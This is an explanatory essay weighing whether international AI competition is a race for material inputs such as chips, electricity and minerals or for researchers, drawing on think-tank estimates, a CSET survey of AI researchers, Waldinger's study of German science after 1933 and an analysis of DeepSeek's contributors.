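# Is AI development a race for resources or for talent, and which do governments pursue?

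## What AI development needs and what each framing claims

Governments often describe the development of artificial intelligence (AI) as a race between states, but they disagree about what the states are racing for. On one account, the state with the most chips, electricity, data and money will lead. On the other, the state where the best researchers choose to work will lead. The disagreement matters for policy because governments obtain chips and recruit researchers in different ways. A government can buy AI chips, and it can stop a rival from receiving them through export controls, which are legal restrictions on sending goods, software or know-how to named countries or buyers. Researchers have to agree to come, and they can turn down even large offers. Chinese state-backed recruitment packages include signing bonuses above $400,000, plus housing, according to *The Weakest Link*, a 2025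 comparison of the United States and China by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation.

### The inputs

Compute is the computing power that developers use to build and run AI systems. Most of it comes from specialised chips in data centres, which can hold tens of thousands of them wired together. The chips and cooling equipment need an uninterrupted supply of electricity. Americans for Responsible Innovation estimates that in 2024 data centres, including those not used for AI, consumed 184 to 231 terawatt-hours in the United States and about 140 in China.

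AI systems learn from data, and developers need several kinds. Pretraining, which gives a language model its general knowledge, takes trillions of tokens (words or fragments of words). Fine-tuning, which teaches the model to follow instructions, takes millions of curated examples. Reinforcement learning, a later stage, trains the model to reason, either on millions of tasks paired with solutions or in interactive environments. A country can have plenty of one kind and little of another, so a single total for "data" is not very informative.

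Capital pays for the other inputs to AI development. *The Weakest Link* leaves it off its list of inputs, but Kai-Fu Lee, a venture capitalist who once ran Google's business in China, includes it. He told IEEE Spectrum, in *Former Google China Head Foresees AI Crisis*, that speed, execution, capital and access to data were what now mattered. Capital usually counts as a material resource, but it pays for salaries as well as chips, so you can't tell from the size of a government's AI budget whether the government thinks it is in a race for resources or for talent.

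The last input is people, who are missing from the standard short description of AI. Ben Buchanan set out that description in 2020 in *The AI Triad and What It Means for National Security Strategy*, a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET): "Machine learning systems use computing power to execute algorithms that learn from data." Algorithms, data and computing power make up the "AI triad". An algorithm, in this sense, is the procedure by which the system learns. Older "expert systems" worked from human knowledge that programmers had written out, while a machine learning system works out how to do the task from examples.

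The triad has no separate element for people, but all three elements depend on them. People most obviously contribute by inventing algorithms, but in Buchanan's own example they do much more. To make GPT-3, an early text generator, engineers at the American laboratory OpenAI assembled almost a trillion words and filtered them down to about 540 gigabytes, devised an algorithm with around 175 billion adjustable values, and ran it on high-performance computers for days. The triad describes what a learning system uses, so anyone who reads it as a list of what a country needs can easily count the chips and forget the engineers. Foreign Affairs' *The U.S. Has AI Competition All Wrong*, which applies the triad to relations between states, singles out compute as the neglected element and calls it a point of leverage between nations.

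*The Weakest Link*, by contrast, argues that no single input can dominate. Chips cannot run without electricity, and compute, electricity and data together achieve nothing without people who can build the system. This is plainly true when an input is missing altogether, but it does not settle which input a state should buy more of when it already has some of each. A government can choose between pursuing resources and pursuing talent only if extra chips can make up for a shortage of researchers; otherwise it has to pursue both.

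### Which people

"Talent" covers at least three groups, and arguments about AI policy often slide from one to another.

Elite researchers are the small group whose work advances the leading AI systems. The usual example is the Google researchers who designed the Transformer, the architecture on which modern language models are built. There is no agreed definition of this group, and the best-known estimates of its size are guesses. In *AI Nationalism* (2018), the British technology investor Ian Hogarth guessed that perhaps 700 people in the world could contribute to leading research and 70,000 could understand it and help commercialise it. Around the same time, Lee put the numbers at maybe a thousand "super experts", a hundred thousand regular experts and a million "mini-experts". Neither man explained his count. Their figures are similar, but this is only weak evidence that the order of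 magnitude is right, and the field has grown since.

A second, much larger group builds and runs the systems. Research engineers write the software that lets a laboratory test ideas quickly. Data centre engineers handle power, cooling and hardware failures, and write the low-level code that makes thousands of chips work on one problem. As models grow, these engineers' work increasingly limits how far a laboratory can scale. Product engineers, who turn a model into something people can use, are a borderline case.

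A wider workforce, including clerks, doctors, soldiers and programmers, uses AI without developing it. This group matters for adoption, the spread of AI into ordinary use across an economy or an armed force. Some analysts think adoption matters more than the race for either resources or talent.

Hogarth thought that the kind of talent AI needs affects which countries can hope to win. If progress depends on a few exceptional people, as the design of the atomic bomb depended on physicists like Fermi and Szilard, then small countries with strong universities have a real chance, and he thought Britain and Canada were already doing far better than their size would suggest. If it takes only a large supply of competent engineers, mathematicians and physicists, the advantage passes to the biggest developed countries, above all the United States and China. *The Weakest Link* gives a projected figure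 of 77,000 doctorates in science, technology, engineering and mathematics in China in 2025, against roughly 40,000 in the United States. These figures are relevant to the supply of engineers but are much weaker evidence about the few hundred people at the top.

### Telling the two races apart

People differ from the material inputs in whether one holder's use excludes another's, whether anyone can own them, and whether they can choose to leave.

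| Input | Does use by one exclude use by another? | Can anyone own it? | Can it leave by its own choice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and data centres | Yes | Yes | No |
| Electricity | Yes | Yes | No |
| Data | No, since copies cost almost nothing, but a holder can keep it secret | In part; copyright and privacy law limit the claim | No |
| Capital | Yes | Yes | No, but its owner can move it |
| People | Their working hours, yes; their published ideas, no | No | Yes, unless the state prevents it |

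Exclusion does not cleanly separate the race for resources from the race for talent. A researcher who works full time in California is as unavailable to a laboratory in Beijing as a chip in a Californian data centre. Shachar (2006), in *The Race for Talent*, observed that governments see recruiting skilled migrants partly as a way to reduce the supply that reaches their competitors. But the migrants' home countries do not lose everything, because emigrants invest at home, keep up their contacts and sometimes return. Economists call this pattern "brain circulation", and the studies that Shachar reviewed had not settled whether it makes up for the departure.

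Chips and talent differ most in ownership. A firm holds title to its chips, and a state can tax, license or seize them, which is partly why compute is easier to govern. Talent, Shachar wrote, cannot be "codified, duplicated, sold, or easily transferred from one person to another". An employer has a contract with the researcher and perhaps some patents, but the ability to do the next piece of research stays with the researcher.

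Researchers can take their skill to another country. A government can try to prevent this with an exit restriction, a rule that forbids people to leave the country or requires them to get official permission first. Such a rule keeps researchers in the country, but it doesn't give the state ownership of their skill or ensure that those who wanted to leave will do good work.

A resource race is competition between states over the material inputs to AI: chips, data centres, electricity, minerals, data and capital. A talent race is competition between states to train, attract and keep the people who develop AI. Each framing also makes a claim about what decides the outcome. The resource framing assumes that material inputs determine who leads, because capable people are common enough or follow the equipment closely enough. The talent framing assumes that any serious contender can get money and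 chips, and that the results depend on who uses them.

### Where the phrases come from

The idea of a talent race is the older of the two, and it began in the study of immigration law, with no reference to AI. Ayelet Shachar, then a law professor at the University of Toronto, argued that scholars had explained immigration rules by domestic politics and global economic pressure and had missed how closely governments watched one another. Canada introduced a points system for skilled migrants in 1967. Australia and later several European states built selective schemes too, and officials came to assume that they would lose people unless they matched what rivals offered, which included permanent residence and eventually citizenship as well as a job. As a sign that the competition was having an effect, Shachar cited a 26 percent fall in the inflow of foreign students to the United States between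 2001 and 2003, while the inflow to Britain rose by more than 36 percent. Visa delays and security screening after September 2001 account for part of the American drop, so the figures do not show how much of the change was due to rival offers. *Recruiting "Super Talent"* (Shachar and Hirschl, 2013) extended the account to top scientists, athletes and artists, with countries "trying to outbid one another". A paper from the Immigration Policy Center objected that many major destinations hardly took part in such a race.

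Lee's 2018 book *AI Superpowers* compared data to oil, and a talk summarised in Stanford Engineering's *Who is winning the artificial intelligence race?* gave the resource side its best-known slogan: "If data is the new oil, China is the new OPEC." Lee argued that deep learning, the form of machine learning behind recent systems, was the only real breakthrough in some sixty years of AI research. Its methods were by then well known, so the advantage had passed from those who discover methods to those who apply them. Applications improve with data, and he estimated that Chinese companies had roughly ten times as much as American ones, with three to four times as many users and three to four times as much detail on each. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Artificial Intelligence Race and the New World Order*, a public interview, he said that the best way to improve an AI system was to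 get more data, not to hire three brilliant scientists.

In the same interview, Lee said all this depended on there being no second breakthrough on the scale of deep learning. If one came, he expected the United States to lead. In a February 2024 talk to The Economic Club of New York (2024), he called generative AI, which produces text and images, the most important technology revolution in human history. ChatGPT, the product that brought it to the public, had come from OpenAI. By Lee's own condition, the 2018 forecast probably no longer holds, though his narrower point about data may. He still compared data to oil in the 2024 talk, and applied the comparison to generative AI, which also improves with more data. But oil is used up when it is burned, while two laboratories can train on the same text without either having less of it.

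Hogarth's essay, from the same year as Lee's book, put both kinds of input into one prediction. He expected rapid progress in machine learning to push governments into protecting national champions, blocking foreign takeovers and attracting talent. He listed nine things a state could do, from funding research to nationalising AI companies. The coercive ones (nationalisation and blocking acquisitions, investments and partnerships) all act on companies. None of them limits where a researcher may live or work, although later summaries sometimes credit him with predicting such limits. His main example was DeepMind, the London laboratory that Google bought for £400 million in 2014. Hogarth wondered whether Britain should have blocked the sale, or should now buy the company back. A government cannot own researchers, but it can control who owns the company that employs them. This helps to explain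 why a government worried about talent would use takeover law, even though the staff can still resign.

Susan Aaronson's *The Age of AI Nationalism and Its Effects* (2024) uses Hogarth's term "AI nationalism" more narrowly, for policies that hamper the production or trade of foreign AI but not for those that advance a country's own. She lists expertise, along with data, capital and computing power, among the things officials might try to restrict. A state can therefore compete for either resources or talent by building up its own supply or by cutting off another country's.

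Most governments fall somewhere between the two framings and pursue both resources and talent. In 2018, by Hogarth's account, China was financing a domestic chip industry through a large state fund while offering incentives for foreign AI specialists to move there. The United States has subsidised chip manufacturing and also runs visa schemes that let foreign graduates stay and work. Governments differ in how much weight they give to each, and this can be hard to judge from a budget. Americans for Responsible Innovation lists access to advanced compute among the reasons researchers prefer the United States, so a government that pays for a data centre may also be recruiting researchers.

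## The case that it is a race for resources

The argument that material inputs decide who leads in AI is mostly about compute. *Compute is a Strategic Resource*, an essay from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, compares compute to oil and steel-making capacity. IAPS argues that compute is valuable to both economies and armed forces, that a few countries and companies hold most of it, that governments can control who gets it, and that demand exceeds supply. On this view, a state with plenty of compute has something its rivals need and can't easily get elsewhere, and even brilliant researchers can do little without chips.

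IAPS cites oil in the Second World War as a precedent. Oil gave the Allies a major advantage over Germany and, after the American embargo of 1941, over Japan, because neither country could produce or obtain enough. IAPS adds that production of leading AI chips is more concentrated today than oil production.

Compute is more like steel mills than oil, because chips keep working after the supplier stops delivering, while a country under an oil embargo burns through its stocks. A chip embargo hurts because other countries keep adding computing capacity. The world's AI computing capacity has grown by a factor of about 3.3 a year since 2022, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. At that rate, a country that added no capacity would lose about 70 percent of its world share within a year, though it could still run everything it ran before. How much this matters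 depends on whether staying near the front of AI development takes more compute every year.

### The supply chain

A company designs an AI chip, and a factory makes it with specialised machines and combines it with memory. The finished chips go into servers in a data centre. Several of these steps are chokepoints, meaning so few suppliers perform them that a state with authority over those suppliers can cut others off.

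Nvidia, an American company, dominates AI chip design. IAPS puts its share of the AI chip market at 80 to 95 percent, while Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts its share of total AI computing power at just over 60 percent, with Google and Amazon supplying much of the rest. The figures probably differ because Google rents out its chips through its cloud service instead of selling them, so they count toward computing power but not sales. According to an estimate in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, Huawei, the main Chinese designer, will produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026.

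Nvidia and Google rely on TSMC, a Taiwanese company that manufactures chips designed by other companies. IAPS estimates that TSMC makes 90 percent of the world's leading-edge logic chips, which perform calculations rather than store data. Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC have built China's best alternative, a production line that uses an older 7-nanometre process. According to *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, a 2026 study by Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues at the research firm Rhodium Group, TSMC has more than eleven times that line's capacity on newer processes alone.

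TSMC in turn depends on lithography machines, which use light to print circuit patterns onto silicon. The most advanced chips need extreme ultraviolet light, and only ASML, a Dutch company, makes machines that use it. Goujon and colleagues use "G7+" to mean the G7 countries, the rest of the European Union and partners such as Taiwan and South Korea. The G7+ supplies all of the world's lithography equipment, 98 percent of the machines that implant ions in silicon and 83 percent of those that etch it.

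Memory may currently limit China more than lithography does, though it gets less attention. An AI processor needs high-bandwidth memory, which feeds it data fast enough to keep it busy. Two South Korean firms, SK Hynix and Samsung, have about 85 percent of that market, and the American firm Micron has the rest. Rhodium calculates that China could make enough processor dies (the bare pieces of silicon) for 1.2 million to 6 million Huawei chips in 2027, compared with the 6 million Blackwell chips Nvidia shipped in the four quarters to the third quarter of 2025. But American rules bar the sale of high-bandwidth memory to China, and the Chinese firm that plans to mass-produce its own has not yet shown that it can.

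China's strength is in minerals. It is the leading refiner of 19 of 20 strategic minerals and produces about 79 percent of the world's germanium, which goes into the fibre-optic cores that carry data between servers. In 2023 Beijing restricted exports of germanium and gallium in response to American chip controls. Americans for Responsible Innovation reports that in the same year China processed 99 percent of the world's heavy rare earths, which go into the magnets in data centre cooling systems. Opening a new rare earth mine outside China takes about eight years on average. The United States and China can therefore each restrict supplies that the other needs.

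Most of the finished chips go into American data centres. American AI firms spent five times as much as Chinese ones on data centre infrastructure in 2022 and 2023, and ten times as much in 2025. Europe is further behind. A single site that Amazon runs for the AI developer Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, appears to hold more computing power than all of Europe's major publicly reported AI data centres combined, according to *The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace paper by Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026).

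The stronger evidence that compute is scarce comes from *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026), published by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. It found that by May 2026 chip production was limiting how fast companies could add compute, because demand had outpaced many manufacturers' forecasts and new factories take years to build. IAPS also points out that a flagship Nvidia chip costs three times what one did five years earlier, after inflation. This is weaker evidence of scarcity because the newer chip also does much more work, and IAPS itself says that hardware has become steadily more cost-effective.

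### How much compute each country has

Published figures for national shares of AI compute differ, mainly because they count different things. The most quoted ones come from a dataset of large AI computing clusters. Epoch AI reported that as of May 2025 the United States had about three-quarters of the world's cluster performance and China 15 percent. IAPS, using the same data, gives the European Union 5 percent. In October 2026 Epoch published another estimate, using customs records and domestic production figures to trace where chips had gone. By that estimate, 72 percent of the AI compute supplied since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including the chips China makes itself.

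China's computing power is hard to measure with either method. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), the paper behind the cluster dataset, says that Chinese owners may have become more secretive but that this has not reduced its coverage. Federal Reserve (2026) staff used the same data but treated the Chinese figures as lower bounds. Smuggling adds to the uncertainty. Epoch's median estimate is that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s (an Nvidia chip used as a unit of computing power) into China by the end of 2025, but the range runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median would be about a third of China's total compute.

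Chinese companies also rent chips abroad. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* tried to include these and arrived at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents. A separate estimate, based on what China's AI models would need for training and use, gave nearly the same number, but ChinaTalk claims to be right only to within an order of magnitude. Stanford HAI puts the world total at 17.1 million, which would give China roughly 16 percent, though the two figures may not refer to the same date. Either 10 or 16 percent can be a reasonable figure for China's share, depending on whether a chip in a foreign data centre is counted under the country that hosts it or the company that rents it.

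The American lead seems to be growing. According to Epoch data relayed by Banyan Hill's investor newsletter, *Chart of the Week*, the United States received 60 to 63 percent of each year's new AI computing power from 2022 to 2024, 72 percent in 2025 and 78 percent in the first half of 2026. The newsletter also reports that China received 18 percent of the world's AI chips but less than 10 percent of the computing power, because the chips it gets are weaker.

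These shares measure what is located inside a country's borders, not what its government or leading laboratories can use. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned an estimated 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, some of it abroad. Much of that capacity is not used to develop the most advanced systems. Epoch AI found in 2026 that the top AI laboratories were probably using less than half of the world's AI compute, although their share was rising. The national shares are therefore a fair guide to which country could support the most AI activity overall, but a much less reliable guide to who can train the best model.

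### Electricity

China is ahead of the United States in electricity. It has added about 50 gigawatts of generating capacity a year since 2010, compared with about 1 gigawatt a year in the United States, according to *Navigating the AI-Energy Nexus with Geopolitical Insight* (Kalra, Wang and Arciniegas Rueda, 2025), a RAND working paper that has not been peer reviewed. China also uses about twice as much electricity as the United States.

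Goujon and colleagues at Rhodium estimate that by 2030 China will have enough spare electricity for 280 gigawatts of data centres, more than double the American figure. Much of this could come from existing coal plants, most of which run less than half the time. The comparison assumes that both countries use American hardware, but Huawei's flagship system needs 2.5 times as much energy as Nvidia's for the same computation. Adjusting for that reduces China's 280 gigawatts to the equivalent of about 110, which Rhodium still considers enough to match American computing capacity in 2030.

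Kalra and colleagues argue that analysts in market economies tend to underestimate what a state can do when it is willing to ignore prices. Their clearest example is a programme to carry power from China's west to its east coast. The central government ordered the lines, state-owned companies bore the cost, and eastern provinces had to take the electricity even if it was not competitive. One 1,287-mile line took less than three years to build. In the United States, the 732-mile TransWest Express line took more than fifteen years to go from proposal to groundbreaking.

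The RAND study uses cases chosen because they were well documented in English and visibly tied to national strategy, so its sample leans towards grand projects. One is Neom, Saudi Arabia's planned desert city, whose cost has risen to $1 trillion even as the government has cut back its scope. Neom is good evidence that a state can keep paying for something the market doesn't want, but it offers little evidence that the state will get what it paid for. China's grid has wasted large amounts of renewable power because transmission lines weren't built as quickly as new plants.

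The ability to order the construction of a power line may still matter more than cheap electricity. Phillips-Robins and colleagues modelled the finances of a 100-megawatt data centre in ten countries, not including China. In the United States, a one-year delay cost about $550 million out of a lifetime value of roughly $10 billion, while a doubling of electricity prices cost $441 million. The same data centre would take about 22 months to start running in the United Arab Emirates, 24 in the United States and 42 in Germany. The model rests on many contestable assumptions, as they acknowledge, but a developer that would lose that much from a delay has good reason to build wherever power is available soonest.

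China, though, has surplus electricity. Rhodium's analysts say power does not constrain Chinese data centres, even those with inefficient Chinese chips. The surplus will become much more valuable if China learns to make advanced chips in volume.

### What more compute buys

All of this matters only if more compute produces better AI. The main evidence is that models trained with more compute score higher on tests of reasoning, a correlation that IAPS notes has held for over a decade and across several orders of magnitude. OpenAI's reasoning models also did better on competition mathematics as their training compute increased. Developers have acted accordingly, and the compute used to train notable models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers*.

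The correlation does not show that compute alone made the models better. Laboratories that could afford the largest training runs could usually also afford the best researchers and data, and later models benefited from better algorithms. Comparing models from one company removes some of these differences, but its staff still learn between one model and the next. The correlation also has exceptions. Stanford HAI reports that OLMo 3.1 Think 32B matches Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, on several benchmarks with nearly ninety times fewer parameters (the adjustable values inside a model). Its developers achieved this by pruning and curating their data and removing duplicates. A parameter count does not measure training compute, but the example shows how much careful work on data can improve a model.

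The form of the relationship also limits what a national lead is worth. Suppose a test score rises by a fixed amount *b* each time compute grows tenfold:

score = *a* + *b* × log₁₀(compute)

The United States has received about 7.2 times as much compute as China, according to Epoch's October 2026 figures. That lead is a little less than one tenfold step (0.86 on a base-10 logarithmic scale). China should reach any given training scale about 15 to 17 months after the United States if the largest training runs grow four- to fivefold a year and each country's largest runs are in proportion to its total compute. This estimate is rough because national totals are a poor guide to the largest runs. But the actual gap has been smaller. Goujon and colleagues, using Epoch's index of general capability, found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by three to fourteen months since 2023. Every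 model that advanced the frontier in that period was American.

The trend is harder to reconcile with the resource case. Between 2022 and 2025, American data centre spending rose from five times China's to ten times, yet Chinese developers narrowed the gap in model capability. Timing may explain some of this, since a data centre paid for in 2025 may not produce a model until later. Rhodium's analysts attribute the rest to better algorithms, evasion of export controls, loopholes in those controls, and distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of someone else's. Evasion and loopholes gave Chinese developers more compute than the spending figures suggest, and distillation let them benefit from compute that American companies had paid for, so none of these counts against the resource case. Better algorithms do, because they come from people. Nobody outside the companies knows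 how much each factor contributed, so the narrowing gap can't show much about whether resources or talent matter more.

Some people go further and argue that a shortage of compute is good for a country. IAPS quotes John Villasenor of the Brookings Institution, who wrote after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model that scarcity "fosters innovation". IAPS replies that if this were true overall, countries would put tariffs on AI chips, companies would sell theirs, and the best algorithms would come from universities, which have little compute. The last two points are fair, but tariffs are a poor test, because governments often tax imports that their own industries need, and Carnegie researchers thought American tariffs on AI servers plausible enough to model. IAPS also notes that when algorithms improve, developers use the savings to train larger models and serve more users, so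 efficiency has not reduced the demand for chips. This answers the claim that less compute is better, but not the more modest claim that a country can do well with less.

### What developers spend on compute and on staff

IAPS calls compute "by far the largest expenditure for AI companies" and cites a report in The Information, a technology news site, that OpenAI spends nearly ten times as much on it as on employee salaries. But AI companies pay much of their staff's compensation in shares, which a figure for salaries would normally leave out. If shares and bonuses together equalled salaries, the ratio would fall to about five to one. Americans for Responsible Innovation mentions alleged bonuses of up to $100 million for the most sought-after researchers.

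Even so, companies probably spend far more on compute than on talent. The biggest American technology companies will spend about $670 billion on computing clusters in 2026, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues. Paying a hundred researchers $100 million each would cost $10 billion, or about 1.5 percent of that sum. The $670 billion overstates spending on AI development, because it includes capacity for serving customers and for renting to other firms.

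Heavy spending on compute does not prove that compute limits progress, although there is a standard economic argument that it should. Suppose progress depends on compute *C* and staff *L* as *C*ᵃ*L*ᵇ. A company that can buy as much of each as it likes at the going price, and spends its budget to make the most progress, will divide the money between them in the ratio *a* to *b*. If it spends ten times as much on compute as on staff, then 1 percent more compute adds about ten times as much progress as 1 percent more staff.

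But the argument holds only if the company can get more of both chips and researchers. If only a few hundred people in the world can do a certain kind of research, and they all have jobs, a laboratory may be unable to hire another one at any reasonable price. Its wage bill would then be small compared with its spending on chips, even if one more such researcher might help it more than another thousand chips. The same problem arises with chips when factories are sold out. Spending on an input reflects how much of it a company managed to buy and at what price, but doesn't measure how much the next unit would help.

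Developers' own statements about what they lack are more direct evidence. In early 2026 the Chinese developers Alibaba and Zhipu AI both named a lack of compute as a key reason why their models lagged behind American ones. In May DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, reportedly told investors that even China's gap in talent followed from its gap in compute, since researchers learn by running experiments and move to laboratories that let them run more. Executives explaining a lag to investors have a reason to blame something outside their control. But Liang's account of how researchers choose their employers is plausible, and it supports the idea that a government can recruit researchers by building data centres. Some who see AI development as a race for resources go further and expect AI running on that compute to do much of the researchers' work.

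### An index without people

Rhodium's August 2026 study scores the whole AI supply chain, probably in more detail than any other recent attempt. It divides the chain into eight layers and scores each from 0 (dependent on others) to 4 (dominant).

| Layer | United States | Rest of G7+ | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical raw materials | 0.1 | 0.2 | 3.0 |
| Energy | 0.6 | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| Semiconductors | 0.7 | 2.5 | 0.6 |
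| Cloud infrastructure | 3.1 | 0.0 | 0.9 |
| AI models | 2.5 | 0.2 | 2.7 |
| Connectivity infrastructure | 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| Connected devices | 0.1 | 1.1 | 2.6 |
| Digital applications and services | 2.9 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

The United States scores barely above China on semiconductors, and American allies hold most of the strength. The score covers equipment, materials, fabrication and memory but leaves out chip design, where American firms lead, so it understates American strength. China's slight lead in AI models should also be read with care, because that score combines capability with downloads of freely available models, and Chinese models are especially popular among those.

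None of the eight layers includes a score for people. The text mentions researchers and engineers, for instance in Liang's remarks, but they add nothing to any country's total. This is because the method relies mainly on each bloc's share of world production, and nobody reports production shares for researchers. People could still be scored, since analysts count where elite AI researchers work. According to the counts that Americans for Responsible Innovation cites, the United States still led in attracting them as of 2022.

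## The case that it is a race for talent

People who see AI development as a race for talent generally accept that building a leading system takes a great deal of compute. But they think any serious contender can buy or rent it, and even Chinese developers have obtained many chips despite export controls. On this view, researchers' knowledge sets the contenders apart.

Published papers contain some of this knowledge. The rest is tacit knowledge, which people pass on by working together and documents do not fully capture. For example, a paper usually describes the training run that worked and leaves out most of the failed ones that taught the team what to avoid. A laboratory that wants this knowledge quickly has to hire someone who has it. According to Mint's *China’s best and brightest tech talent is going back to China*, Wu Yonghui, who helped develop Google's Gemini models, now heads research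 at the AI arm of ByteDance, TikTok's parent company. Mint also reports that Yao Shunyu left OpenAI and became chief AI scientist at the Chinese company Tencent.

Proponents also argue that a few teams make most of the advances, so a country needs hundreds of the right people more than hundreds of thousands of graduates. Damien Ma and Binyi Yang, who count AI researchers for Carnegie China, take this view in the Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* (2026) and call competition over AI models "essentially a proxy competition for talent".

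How much talent matters depends on how fast methods spread. If publication spread them at once, every laboratory would have the same methods and the one with the most chips would probably win. If they spread only when people change jobs, a country could protect its lead by keeping its researchers, and a rival could catch up by recruiting a few of them. Methods may spread more easily from China than from the United States. China's top laboratories mostly publish the details of their models, while the best American models are proprietary, according to *Two Loops* (2026), a paper from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which advises Congress. American developers can therefore learn much from Chinese papers, but a Chinese developer that wants to know how the leading American models work has more reason to hire someone who built one.

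### What researchers say they lack

In June and July 2022, CSET asked AI researchers in the United States whether they were short of compute, data or colleagues. It published the results the next year as *The Main Resource is the Human*. Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues (2024) used the same survey for a conference paper, *Resource Democratization*.

The researchers listed 27,172 people at American institutions who had published in at least one of 20 leading AI journals and conferences between 2016 and 2021. They added 3,894 people with AI jobs in industry, whom they found through LinkedIn. The CSET report gives the number of respondents as more than 400 and the conference paper as more than 500, but both describe the same group, of whom 410 finished the questionnaire and 123 answered part of it. If everyone on the list received an invitation, fewer than 2 percent replied. Two-thirds of those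 who finished worked in universities and 29 percent in industry.

CSET asked respondents about the project from the past five years that had contributed most to their field. Ninety percent rated "specialized knowledge, talent, or skills" as very or extremely important to its success, while 52 percent said the same of large amounts of compute and 51 percent of unique data. This is weak evidence, because few researchers would say that skill mattered little to their best work.

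When asked what they would spend the money on first if their current project's budget doubled, 52 percent of respondents said they would hire people, about a fifth said they would buy compute, and a similar share said they would collect or clean data. The 52 percent combines two answers, hiring researchers and hiring programmers or engineers, which makes the margin look somewhat larger than it would if each were counted separately.

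CSET also asked respondents how often a shortage had changed their plans in the past two years. They had turned down or abandoned projects for lack of data or available researchers more often than for lack of compute. Still, 76 percent had at least sometimes revised a project because of a compute shortage, while 43 percent had never turned a project down for that reason.

The last set of questions was about the whole field. The table gives the share of respondents who strongly agreed that each factor had driven AI progress over the previous decade, or would drive it over the next.

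| Factor | Past decade | Next decade |
|---|---|---|
| More compute | 59% | 40% |
| More or better data | 47% | 44% |
| Greater support for AI projects | 33% | 42% |
| More researchers in the field | 32% | 35% |
| Better algorithms | 31% | 53% |

Only the changes for compute and algorithms were statistically significant. Respondents expected better algorithms to matter a great deal, and people have to invent those. But only about a third strongly agreed that having more researchers would drive progress. This fits the argument about elite researchers better than a plan to train as many engineers as possible.

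CSET warned that the forecast about algorithms might reflect what researchers enjoy. In a passage quoted by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, it said researchers tend to find progress through computing power alone less interesting than progress that needs their creativity, even though more compute has often beaten more ingenuity. The survey also ended a few months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, which set off the present spending on data centres. Researchers who said in 2022 that compute mattered less than colleagues might well answer differently now.

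The biggest problem with applying the survey to a race between states is that heavy users of compute answered differently. The more compute respondents had used, the more they worried about getting enough, and the more often they had changed their plans for lack of it. CSET found that heavy users also chose compute more often as their top budget priority. Gelles and colleagues accept that a shortage of compute was holding back work on large general-purpose models, but say that this affected only a small minority of AI researchers. Governments that talk about an AI race mostly have that minority in mind. The survey probably included few of them, since university and industry respondents reported using similar numbers of chip-hours on their most demanding projects, which would be surprising if many industry respondents had worked on the largest systems.

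DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, claims that researchers follow compute, but a CSET survey suggests that better pay attracts more of them. When CSET asked academics what might draw them into industry, 35 percent called better computing resources a significant factor and 70 percent named better pay, according to Gilbert + Tobin.

### German science after 1933

*Bombs, brains, and science* (Waldinger, 2016) compares how losing scientists and losing facilities affected the output of German science departments. Some departments lost people when the Nazi government dismissed many scientists, and others lost facilities when Allied bombing destroyed university buildings in the Second World War. These losses had nothing to do with how well a department was doing its research. This avoids a problem with comparing universities, which is that good departments attract both good scientists and good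 facilities. The losses also show what happens to research when people or facilities disappear, which opinion surveys can't.

When a department lost 10 percent of its human capital, meaning its scientists and their skill, its output fell by 0.2 standard deviations (a measure of how widely output typically varies). Losing 10 percent of its physical capital reduced output by 0.05 standard deviations, a quarter as much. Departments that lost buildings recovered, but those that lost scientists were still producing less in the long run. The loss of star scientists did the most damage.

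This is the best causal evidence for the talent case, because it comes from actual losses rather than people's opinions of their own importance. But it doesn't show how a government should spend its money, since 10 percent of a department's scientists may not cost the same as 10 percent of its buildings. It also comes from a period when most research needed much less equipment. Waldinger doubted how well the result applies to sciences that depend on expensive machines such as particle accelerators, and AI now depends on expensive machines too.

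*The returns to physical capital* (Baruffaldi and Gaessler, 2026) suggests why the bombed departments may have recovered so well. Laboratory space and basic equipment are generic, so a university that loses them can buy more, but it can't replace a leading scientist in the same way. AI chips fall between the two. An American laboratory that lost a tenth of its chips could replace them after a wait, much as a German university rebuilt its laboratories. A Chinese laboratory under export controls might not be able to replace them at all. So Waldinger's result supports the talent case only where laboratories can buy chips, and American policy aims to stop China from buying them.

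### DeepSeek

DeepSeek seemed to show that talented staff could make up for a shortage of chips. In January 2025 it released R1, a reasoning model that outperformed earlier American systems on some tests. The company had said that training V3, the model it built R1 on, cost just $6 million.

*A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (Zegart and Johnston, 2025) used OpenAlex, a catalogue of research publications, to reconstruct the careers of the 223 people credited on DeepSeek's first five papers, which appeared between January 2024 and February 2025. Of the 201 people whose affiliations could be found, more than half (111) had only ever belonged to Chinese institutions. Another 49 had belonged to an American institution at some point, 31 of them for just one year. Many of the contributors, especially the central ones, already had substantial publication records,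 which does not fit the popular story that DeepSeek succeeded with inexperienced young researchers.

The study also supports the claim that small groups do much of the important work. Thirty-one people, whom Zegart and Johnston call the Key Team, contributed to all five DeepSeek papers. DeepSeek listed 194 contributors on R1 but named only 18 as core contributors, four of whom had also been core contributors to an earlier paper. Such a short list suggests that a rival who wanted to copy DeepSeek would start with a few dozen people, though it doesn't prove that the other 176 were easy to replace.

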